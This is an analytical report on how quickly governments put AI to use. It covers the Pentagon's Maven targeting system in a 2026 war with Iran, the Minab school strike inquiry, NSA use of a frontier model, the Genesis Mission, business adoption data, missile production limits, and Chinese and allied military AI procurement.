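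Estimates of how much Maven sped up the war differ widely. CSIS puts the first day's pace at ten times what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry write that the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI, because the number of targets a military can strike also depends on how many aircraft and missiles it has available.

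All these figures measure pace. A count of 13,000 targets does not show how many the strikes destroyed, how many were the right targets or whether hitting them helped end the war. The total included about 1,450 industrial sites, 1,500 air defense sites and over 2,000 command and control sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military one, but news media reported that civilian facilities were destroyed.

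The Pentagon's figures on Maven's use have the same weakness. Daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, roughly 45 times the earlier level, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. A heavy civilian chatbot user might use a quarter of a million tokens a day, so the peak equals the use of 80,000 such people. It shows how much computing power the military needed in a crisis, but not how much useful work Maven did, because an agent that reads the same report 100 times also uses a lot of tokens.

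Faster targeting also exposed a lack of information about munitions stocks. Software can find another 1,000 targets overnight, but the military still needs enough missiles to hit them. Stanley said the war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

### The Minab school strike

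On February 28, the first day of the war, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to 180, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base that US forces were attacking.

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible for the strike on the school. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. Central Command had drawn up the target using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the same story, carried in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The school building had once been part of the base.

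The United States had information that could have saved the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached commanders because the digital tool the analyst used had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

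Commanders may also have ignored more general warnings that their database of Iranian targets was badly out of date, according to a CNN report relayed in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026). US targeting doctrine includes an optional extra check on the underlying intelligence, but it remains unclear whether anyone used it before the strike.

People disagree about what part AI played in the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said people had missed subtle changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school. It adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have prevented it. In September, a Bloomberg investigation quoted officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry who blamed outdated intelligence,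 cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the Bloomberg findings, but its headline goes too far, because the officials named AI as only one of the causes and the Pentagon has not published a conclusion. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. If so, nobody was making that check, though these staff thought the software was.

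Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company updated Maven so it can re-examine intelligence and flag errors that human reviewers had missed. The change suggests that an automated check was feasible, though it doesn't prove that Palantir was to blame.

The accounts are compatible. People made the original error years before Maven had a language model, and a military without AI could have attacked the same wrong address. AI may still have contributed by leaving staff less time to notice the error and by making them wrongly confident that the software would catch it. The Pentagon had installed a new model much faster than it had repaired the underlying database.

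By late November, almost nine months after the strike on an Iranian girls' school, the Pentagon did not appear to have released the findings of its investigation. The head of Central Command had said on May 19 that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers say that a general from outside the command had submitted an initial version in April and that Central Command had kept it since, KEYT reported. They publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

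Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from leaks. Even Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) relies on officials involved in the American inquiry, so it does not independently confirm their account.

### Did checking keep pace with speed?

If the share of wrong targets stays the same, a faster military makes more mistakes:

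wrong targets per day = targets per day × share that are wrong

At an error rate of 1%, 100 targets a day include one mistake and 1,000 include ten. To keep mistakes to one a day, a military that speeds up tenfold has to cut its error rate to 0.1%. It could do so with better software, better data or more checking.

Checking targets more carefully takes more people. If a careful review of one target takes two hours, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours, or a day's work for 250 analysts on eight-hour shifts. At five minutes per target, about ten analysts could finish in a day, but they would be unlikely to find an old note in an unconnected system.

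Under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to the Bloomberg investigation. The team at Central Command reportedly shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. A Central Command spokesman denied that only one person remained but gave no other number, TribLIVE reported. A former Pentagon employee told TribLIVE that work on updating the lists of places not to strike had stopped.

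Old data on Maven's accuracy also support caution. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon figures published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, such as poor weather, Maven identified less than 30%. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since then. The old figures also measure how well Maven recognized objects in images, and recognizing a building correctly would not have shown whether it was now a school.

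Supporters argue that AI can save civilians. A Maven team member claimed that the ten Afghans an American drone killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's departure had not delayed the project. Stanley hopes that people and machines will catch each other's mistakes. This is reasonable, since a program could check every target against public maps without tiring.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm so far. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, the men in the vehicle were farm workers on their way home, and two of them died. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, Maven found the vehicle but could not identify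 the people inside.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), a companion article from the monitoring group Airwars, finds that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced AI targeting in Somalia. This does not show that AI caused the rise, because the number of strikes and the rules for them can change at the same time. But it puts the burden of proof on officials who say the software makes war safer. The Pentagon could respond by publishing the number of strikes on wrong targets before and after it introduced Maven, but it does not appear to have done so.

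### The NSA and Mythos

Intelligence agencies can move faster. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and within about two weeks Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was using it. One of the sources said use was also spreading within the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of. At the time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security.

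The NSA began using Anthropic's model after one of the shortest delays on record between a lab's announcement and government use. The delay may have been even shorter, because a source said the NSA was among the unnamed organizations to which Anthropic had given access. The NSA evidently wanted the model enough to use it despite the designation that led other offices to stop using Claude.

Axios could not determine how the NSA was using Mythos. Other organizations with access mostly used it to search their own systems for flaws. Officials still called the NSA's use "experimental" that summer, so two weeks is how long the agency took to start trying the model, not how long it took to change its operations.

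In 2007, the NSA deployed the Real Time Regional Gateway in Iraq, a system that combined intercepted communications with satellite images and reports from raids. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) reports that processing the data inside the country cut the wait for information from days or weeks to hours or minutes. Goldman works for the NSA. The gain came from combining and moving data, long before language models could read it.

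US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks, could use a model like Mythos to defend American systems and to break into foreign ones. It can test the model on commercial software without revealing secrets. Planning an attack is harder because the names of targets and the methods of entry may be Top Secret. For that work, the model has to run on an isolated network with its own chips, cleared engineers and authorization. Cyber Command may therefore get a model quickly for defense but wait much longer to use it for secret operations.

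### Why cyber and analysis change faster than weapons

A model that finds software flaws can describe a flaw and sometimes write a program that exploits it. A specialist can run that program on a test machine and see within minutes whether it works. Grossman and Goldman explain that models write code so well partly because answers are easy to check and there is plenty of code to learn from. In warfare, good data are scarce, and a wrong prediction may become obvious only after a battle.

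Analysts also work mostly with text and images on computers they already have. If a new model summarizes reports badly, they can switch back to the old one the next day, while a missile with a faulty guidance model has to return to the factory. Even when the model is ready, the military still has to build the missile, test it in flight and train crews.

AI can spread quickly in weapons too, if the weapons are already mass-produced. Ukraine put image models on cheap drones so the drones could keep tracking a target after Russian jamming cut the link to the pilot. Expensive weapons had used similar technology since the 1970s. Ukraine did not have to design a new aircraft around the models, so it avoided the slowest part of a normal weapons program.

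Adopting a model quickly also does not necessarily give an agency an advantage. Grossman and Goldman point out that smaller, specialized models found some of the same flaws as Mythos, and argue that a good enough model connected to the right data can matter more than the newest one. The NSA's early access may therefore have given it only a small lead over a rival with weaker models but skilled hackers. The lead would be larger for flaws that only Mythos can find.

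### A pattern to test

Maven's history suggests that a new model spreads quickly where a platform, links to data and trained users already exist. Claude could reach soldiers through software they already knew, with data sources that Palantir had spent years connecting. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, six months after Claude's arrival on classified networks was announced. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, it moved Maven to other models before it had finished moving the rest of its classified work.

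New software without that foundation takes longer. Stanley said in September that the path from a public call for proposals to an authorization to operate "could be 18 months", Defense One reported. On this view, the conversion lag was much longer than the 15 months between Claude's announcement and the Iran war, because that period leaves out more than seven years of earlier work that made the quick adoption possible.

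Urgency is another possible explanation. According to Kraus, an earlier Palantir platform gained 250 users in Afghanistan within eight weeks in 2011, even though it was new to them. They were at war and wanted help tracking roadside bombs. But the special operators in Somalia in 2017 were also at war, and they unplugged Maven because it did not help them.

Urgency can make people try a tool, but it doesn't make a bad tool useful. A better test of how much preparation matters is to compare two offices in peacetime that do similar work and get the same model, when only one already has the platform and the data. If the prepared office isn't much faster, Maven's long history matters less than it seems, and a government that starts today could catch up within a year or two. If it is much faster, a government without such a platform could receive the best model the day it was released and still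 need years to use it well in war.

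## Can a government turn a lab's lead into industrial strength?

A government can order its soldiers and analysts to use a new model. Hegseth, for example, could make GenAI.mil available to 3 million Pentagon personnel. The government has much less control over industry, because private companies own most American factories and adopt AI when their managers expect it to be profitable.

Companies also avoid most of the delays that agencies face. Unless she handles sensitive defense data, a factory owner can subscribe to a public model the day it is released, without an authorization to operate or security-cleared engineers. Nearly all of her delay after release comes from learning to use the model.

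The state can still influence a business owner. Suppose she runs an 80-person firm that makes rocket motors for missiles, and a model could help her find cracks in X-ray images of the motors. A national laboratory could develop the model and share it. The Pentagon could give her a reason to invest by signing a long contract for more motors, or it could subsidize a new scanner. It could also change its inspection standard to accept the model's readings. Or it could use emergency laws, like the one Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, to compel her to put military orders first.

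The standard may matter most in this case. Until the Pentagon accepts the model's readings, she has to pay someone to reinspect every motor, so the model adds to her costs. A subsidy would not solve that problem.

### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, the largest American attempt to put AI to use through research. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). He compared it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb program. The government owns the laboratories, huge scientific datasets and some of the fastest supercomputers, but this time it needs companies for the frontier models.

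Within a month, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, had signed memorandums of understanding, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). The order also set deadlines. A blank cell in the table means there is no confirmed public result.

| Due | Task | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges | 26 published by February 13 |
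| February 22 | Identify available computing power | |
| March 24 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data | |
| July 22 | Review robotic laboratories | |
| August 21 | Try to demonstrate a first working platform on at least one challenge | Video shown on July 22 |
| November 24 | Report to the president on the first year | |

The Department of Energy published the 26 challenges described in Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) on time, since the White House had another 30 days to review the department's list. It is less clear whether the department met the August deadline. Officials showed the platform a month early, but in a pre-recorded video and after several delays. Johney Green, director of the Savannah River National Laboratory, said his laboratory was looking forward to using the platform "as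 it emerges", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026).

The platform is meant to remove a delay that has slowed the Pentagon. The department has arranged access centrally, so a scientist does not have to buy a lab's model herself. She signs in with her institution's account, chooses a model, generates a key and starts work. In July the department promised access to 278 research teams from 342 institutions. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory said her colleagues had spent several months on the technical and administrative problems of signing in.

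By October, the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That month the department awarded $159 million to 12 larger ones. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed computer simulation of its experimental fusion machine, and the University of Illinois will look for better ways to extract rare earths, which many motors and electronic devices need.

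These projects may eventually help industry, but a discovery still has to get from the laboratory to a factory. If the Illinois team finds a better chemical process, a company has to license it, test it at a larger scale, raise money and build a plant. The mission's targets reflect this. They include commercial fusion power in the 2030s and training for 100,000 scientists and engineers over ten years, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

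The Genesis Mission's main goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research in ten years, which would require growth of about 7.2% a year. There is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity. If officials count papers, they could reach the goal by having AI write more of them. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank IFP, recommends that the Department of Energy choose challenges with quantifiable outcomes, and that Congress require clear goals before supporting the program.

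Money is another constraint. Around 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised $2.5 billion (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The companies' share includes computing power and access to models, so its real value depends on how they price these products. Some of the agencies' money may come at the expense of other research. The White House's top science official told lawmakers in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

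Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work, and in late November the department was still running on stopgap funding. Gil says preparing old datasets for AI will also take a huge effort. CIA officials make the same complaint about their own files.

### A first result

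The mission's most concrete product so far is Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle that NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, announced in June. Engineers designed it with AI and supercomputers and made it with 3D printing. The agency reports that this was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing, but does not give the actual times and costs or identify the project it used for comparison.

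NNSA calls Aires Tide the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform, although the Energy Department did not show the platform until a month later. The engineers probably relied more on the supercomputers, printers and experts their laboratories already had than on the platform. If so, Aires Tide resembles Maven, where language models spread quickly because the Pentagon had spent years preparing.

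Even with AI, the engineers still had to run physical tests. In May, they dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over a proving ground in Utah. They will use the results to improve later designs.

### How many businesses use AI?

The Census Bureau's latest survey found that 25.0% of American businesses use AI and another 28.2% expect to start within six months, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The bureau surveys about 1.2 million businesses and collects answers every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. It now asks about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a chatbot used for accounting counts, and earlier figures are not comparable.

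| Group | Share using AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 25.0% | Late 2026 |
| Computing and publishing | Over 60% | Late 2026 |
| All businesses | 19.8% | Early May 2026 |
| Information | 39.7% | Early May 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | Early May 2026 |
| Businesses with at least 250 employees | About 37% | Early May 2026 |

The May figures come from Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. AI adoption in manufacturing, wholesale and retail was below the national average, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). Manufacturing's lag is the most worrying of the three for industrial strength.

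The share of American businesses using AI rose by about five percentage points between May and late 2026. At that pace, it would reach half by about mid-2029. Adoption rarely grows at a constant rate, though, and growth has already slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census data from the winter of 2025–26, finds that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32% of workers. The 18% figure counts a shop with three employees the same as a carmaker. TechInformed compares it with another survey estimate of 78%, which is weighted by employment, and attributes much of the gap to large employers adopting first. That can explain only part of the gap, because weighting the Census data by employment raises the figure only to 32%. The rest probably comes from differences in whom the surveys asked and what they counted as use.

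Firms that use AI also tend to use it in only a few parts of their business. In the Census data, 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer functions, and sales was the most common. A motor maker that uses a chatbot for advertisements counts as an adopter even if nothing has changed on its factory floor.

None of these figures measures whether firms that use AI produce more. Lichtenberg judges that AI has so far led to a boom in investment but not in productivity, though he bases this on spending and jobs rather than a direct measure of output.

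### Does power follow invention or use?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that national power depends more on how widely a country uses a major technology than on who invents it. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which can improve many industries. According to the theory, a country gains more from spreading such a technology through hundreds of old industries than from inventing it, though the invention may bring large profits in a new industry.

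A new technology takes time to spread because so much else has to change. Schneider and Mittelsteadt's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* quotes Ding as writing that electricity took more than five decades to transform manufacturing. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and gained little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings and engineers who understood the new methods.

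Ding therefore emphasizes training. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemical invention, but the United States trained more chemical engineers and could apply European discoveries in more industries. Schneider and Mittelsteadt also use his work to explain how the United States later stayed ahead of Japan in computing.

A simple formula shows how a country with weaker models could come out ahead:

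national gain = share of the economy using AI × average gain where it is used

If country A has the best models and gains 50% in the tenth of its economy that uses them, its national gain is 5%. If country B gains only 30% but uses AI in three tenths of its economy, its gain is 9%. Country A would have to use AI in 18% of its economy to match that. Governments can try to raise this share directly, as China does with its adoption targets.

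The main reply to Ding is that AI, unlike electricity, may be able to help with its own adoption. An AI agent might plan a new factory layout, write the software that connects the machines and teach the staff to use them. If so, a country short of engineers could rent their equivalent from a lab, and adoption could take years instead of decades. Better models would then increase both terms in the formula, which would make invention more important than Ding thinks.

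The adoption figures support this reply for some kinds of work. AI use is highest in computing, publishing and finance, where most work happens on screens and an agent can do much of the reorganizing itself. It is lower in manufacturing, where someone has to move the machines, stop production and pay for both, so Ding's argument is stronger there. A rapid rise in factory productivity without much more training or hiring of engineers would be evidence against it.

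Neither argument means that the inventor's country will benefit most. OpenAI can sell the same model to a German toolmaker and an American one, and the German firm may have more people who know how to use it. Schneider and Mittelsteadt also expected spying, hiring and open models to erode the American lead, so they advised the government to prioritize spreading AI over protecting it.

### Why AI can't quickly refill a missile stock

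The Iran war used up missiles faster than the United States could make them. Suppose the Pentagon wants to replace 1,000 missiles of one type. Suppliers can make 60 guidance units a month and the final factory can assemble 80 missiles, but the motor plant can make only 20 motors. The slowest part sets the pace:

missiles per month = the smallest of 60, 80 and 20 = 20

An AI system that doubled the speed of final assembly would not produce any extra missiles, because the supply of motors limits output to 20 a month. Replacing the stock at that rate takes 50 months, so the Pentagon decides to pay for a larger motor plant that can make 60 motors a month. The times below are hypothetical.

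| Step | Months without AI | Months with AI | What AI can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the contract and funding | 4 | 2 | Draft and check documents | Decisions by officials and Congress |
| Design the plant | 8 | 2 | Draw plans and simulate production | Safety approval for explosives |
| Build and equip it | 14 | 13 | Schedule workers and deliveries | Construction and special machines |
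| Test the new motors | 6 | 5 | Choose tests and analyze results | Making, aging and firing motors |
| Total | 32 | 22 | | |

Physical steps take up much of the remaining time. Workers mix the propellant from a powder and a rubbery binder, pour it into the motor case and leave it to harden for days. A hidden crack can make the propellant burn too fast and burst the motor, so engineers X-ray the motors and fire samples in hot and cold conditions. A model can read the X-rays in seconds, but it can't make the propellant harden sooner without changing the recipe. The plant also needs ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient that few companies make.

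The old plant makes 640 missiles during the 32 months. The new, larger plant then makes the other 360 in six months, so the job takes 38 months. With AI, the new plant opens after 22 months and the job takes about 31. The new plant saves 12 months, and AI saves almost seven more. Even if AI finished the contract and the design in a day, construction, testing and production would still take 30 months.

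The AI boom could also slow this work. Companies are spending heavily on concrete, steel and electrical equipment for data centers. Lichtenberg reports an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists that construction employment linked to data centers has grown by 319,000 jobs since 2022, relative to the wider trend in construction. A motor plant may have to compete with data centers for electricians and switchgear.

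AI might help more by changing the missile's design than by speeding up its production. Engineers could look for a propellant that uses less of the scarce ingredient, or design a body that a factory can print in one piece, in the spirit of Aires Tide. Each change would need new tests, and dropping a test vehicle from a great height proves much less than firing a missile with a motor, guidance and a warhead. But if a new design avoided the motor plant's limit, the Pentagon could use the 60 guidance units that suppliers can already make each month.

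## Do other governments move faster?

China's military often gives contractors only three to six months to deliver an AI tool, and NATO bought the Maven Smart System in six months. Both are fast, but each covers only one step in putting a model to use. No other government appears to have published enough to show that it puts new models to wide and useful work sooner than the United States does.

### Must Chinese companies cooperate?

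Many American writers assume that China's government can put private AI to use faster because Chinese companies can't refuse. According to The Cipher Brief, "China can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow," while the United States has to pass a bill first. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that a lack of computing power and slow procurement hold the United States back, while Chinese AI companies and the military already work closely together.

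The claim has some basis. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to support state intelligence work, and under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Communist Party wants civilian industry to strengthen the armed forces. A Chinese lab that publicly refused the military's terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's, would be defying the party.

But an order speeds up only the steps that a company controls. In the earlier hypothetical case, the total would still be 14 months even if the company were forced to sign on the first day, because its clearance takes longer than the contract. The same Cipher Brief article also says that armed forces need years to absorb AI, which undercuts its claim.

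### What the tenders show

The Chinese military publishes thousands of tenders for companies to bid on. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They included software to predict social unrest from news and social media, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Many had a deadline of three to six months after signing.

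That is about as long as Google's model took to get from a Pentagon award to GenAI.mil, and less than half as long as ChatGPT took. But the Chinese figure is a deadline for the contractor, and the requests don't show whether anyone delivered a working tool or whether soldiers used it. The short deadlines also seem to apply mainly to small experiments. The Chinese military normally allows two years to develop general projects and three for key ones, according to *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?* (Liao and Arostegui, 2026).

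The contracts it awarded were small too. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 award notices from the same two years. The 2,090 with published values averaged about $256,000, roughly an eighth of what the Pentagon initially committed to each frontier lab. A contract of that size can pay for a trial but not for an army-wide service.

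McFaul and colleagues also tested whether China's military buys from new kinds of companies. Among the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts, nearly three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won more contracts than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties, so China has added new suppliers without replacing the old ones.

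### How the military uses DeepSeek

The Chinese lab DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and released its best-known one, R1, in January 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that by May 2, a senior engineer at a state-owned aircraft design institute had said his team used DeepSeek. That was a little over three months after R1's release, although the users were fighter jet designers, not soldiers.

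Cheung and Lau also found dozens of procurement documents, from about six months of 2025, in which the military requested tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies won most of the contracts. But the military's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so a few dozen is a tiny share. Cheung and Lau call adoption "nascent". Some military researchers reported that one DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

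Later requests come from a congressional investigation, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes.

| Date | What the Chinese military asked for |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM models, from the lab Zhipu, on a military office network |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
| May 2026 | Four families of Chinese models on an internal network without internet access |
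| July 2, 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records |
| July 10, 2026 | DeepSeek for a training range where staff practice cyberattacks |

The May notice only invited comments, and by then GenAI.mil had been open to Pentagon staff for five months. The investigators did not identify a live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek. The notices show that the Chinese military was still arranging basic access to commercial models in mid-2026, but they can't prove that it is behind, because it may have better systems that it keeps secret.

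Freely downloadable models also weaken the argument about forced cooperation, because a military can install them on an isolated network without asking the lab for anything. China's advantage here is that its best labs publish their models, but any other government can download them too. Cooperation matters more when a military wants a lab's unreleased models or its engineers. The investigators reported with "moderate confidence" that a Chinese military cyber unit had a channel to Zhipu, based on several visits to the company's headquarters by people linked to the unit.

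Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defense systems, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). A rival's military can therefore benefit from an American lab's lead without a contract, and perhaps while the Pentagon is still approving the same model.

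### What slows China down

By 2019, only about 2,000 civilian firms had approval to supply China's military, which Liao and Arostegui blame on complex licensing, strict secrecy and weak protection for intellectual property. Ten state-owned conglomerates dominate the defense industry. Their top executives hold the rank of vice minister, which helps the companies get contracts with vague specifications and flexible deadlines. Many of the tenders that Probasco and colleagues read also required bidders to have operated for at least three years. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, could not have bid for those itself, though an older company could have offered to install its model.

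Data are another weakness. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has nothing like the years of combat video that the Pentagon used to develop Maven. *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from journals linked to the Chinese military. The articles describe real-world data as scarce and poorly integrated, particularly for submarine warfare and air combat, and describe commanders as knowing too little about AI. One proposal is to lend officers to big civilian construction projects to practice working with AI. Journal articles may not reflect what units do, but *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, an earlier study from CSET at Georgetown University, reported that Chinese experts had similar concerns about data, standards and testing.

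Since 2016, China's army, navy and air force have run their own purchasing programs. If the navy and the air force record the same ship in different formats, somebody has to reconcile the records before one model can use both. In April 2024, the military set up an Information Support Force to run its shared networks, which suggests its leaders saw a problem. Little public evidence shows how much rivalry between the services delays the military's use of AI.

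President Xi Jinping's purges have removed many of the people who would make these decisions. On January 24, 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the military's top general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its joint staff. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports that five of the six men Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are now gone. Earlier purges removed a former head of the department that develops and buys weapons. Officials who have just seen their superiors arrested over contracts have good reason to delay signing new ones.

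The purges could also speed up adoption. Lim argues that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines can make up for their weaknesses, though the official line is that machines can't replace commanders. Lim searched the military's newspaper and found 153 articles in 2025 that gave human commanders the final say over AI, up from 45 in 2018. This was a 3.4-fold increase, compared with a 2.6-fold increase in the newspaper's coverage of AI. Lim notes that these counts measure only what the military is willing to print, so they may not reflect what its officers believe.

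American export controls also limit which chips China can buy, and the tenders show that its military wants chips designed by Nvidia and AMD. Sunny Cheung, who co-wrote the DeepSeek study, told Reuters that the military was moving to Chinese chips. Reuters found demand for Huawei chips but could not confirm the shift, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Part of the shortage results from Beijing's own policy. The Cipher Brief reported that the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but that Nvidia had delivered none because Beijing was steering the companies toward domestic suppliers.

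An American official would recognize many of these problems, including poor data, untrained commanders and a hard path for new suppliers. A less familiar problem in China is that intelligence may become less objective if analysts use models built to follow party ideology, as Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* warns. Even if such models spread quickly, they could do harm by producing analysis that matches what leaders want to hear.

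### China's targets for the wider economy

China also sets adoption targets for its civilian economy, which the United States does not. Under the AI Plus plan of August 2025, the government wants AI devices, agents and other applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It is unclear from the plan whether these are percentages of people, companies or devices.

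The closest official measure is the number of people who use generative AI. The China Internet Network Information Center reported 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population, and 602 million in December, or 42.8%. If the share kept rising by 6.3 percentage points every six months, it would reach 68% in December 2027, just short of the target.

But a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user, so this figure is weak evidence about factories. Wang and colleagues write that Chinese factories already use AI to manage inventory, and they expect the military to borrow the methods, but they don't say how many factories do this. The 42.8% is also a share of Chinese people, so it isn't comparable to the 25% of American businesses that use AI.

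### NATO and Britain

NATO signed its contract for a version of Maven on March 25, 2025. It said the purchase had taken six months from stating the requirement, which made it one of the fastest in its history. It also said its operations command would begin using the system within 30 days of the announcement in April. NATO could move quickly because it bought a finished product that the Pentagon and Palantir had spent years developing. The six months also don't include connecting data from 32 member countries. The contract covered NATO's own command, so a member that wants Maven for its national army has to arrange that separately.

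Britain has concentrated on testing. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November, Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute. By June 2024, a year after the announcement, Anthropic had let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

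This shows that a government can get early access without owning the lab. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and the other two are American. But the institute's staff only test models for dangerous abilities. A British intelligence analyst who wants the same model for her daily work has to wait for the same steps as an American analyst.

### Israel and Ukraine

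Israel's military already had a cloud contract with Microsoft when Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023. By March 2024, its use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was almost 200 times as high as in the week before the attack, the Associated Press found in February 2025. The starting level may have been very low, and the figure doesn't measure results. But the increase took only about five months, because the military did not have to find a vendor or move its data first.

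The speed had drawbacks. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that translation software had confused an Arabic word for part of a rocket launcher with the word for "payment". The person checking the translation missed the mistake, but the officer happened to notice it. It could otherwise have put people discussing payments on a target list.

Israel also learned that a vendor can withdraw its services. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft did this to enforce its own terms of service, without an order from the US government.

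Ukraine has the shortest feedback loop between soldiers and developers. If Russian troops change their jamming methods on Monday, a drone unit can send its recordings directly to the company that writes the software, try a new version on Thursday and report back that night, without waiting for a central office to rewrite the requirements. The Ukrainian government supports such companies through Brave1, an agency it founded in April 2023, and lets units earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for more drones.

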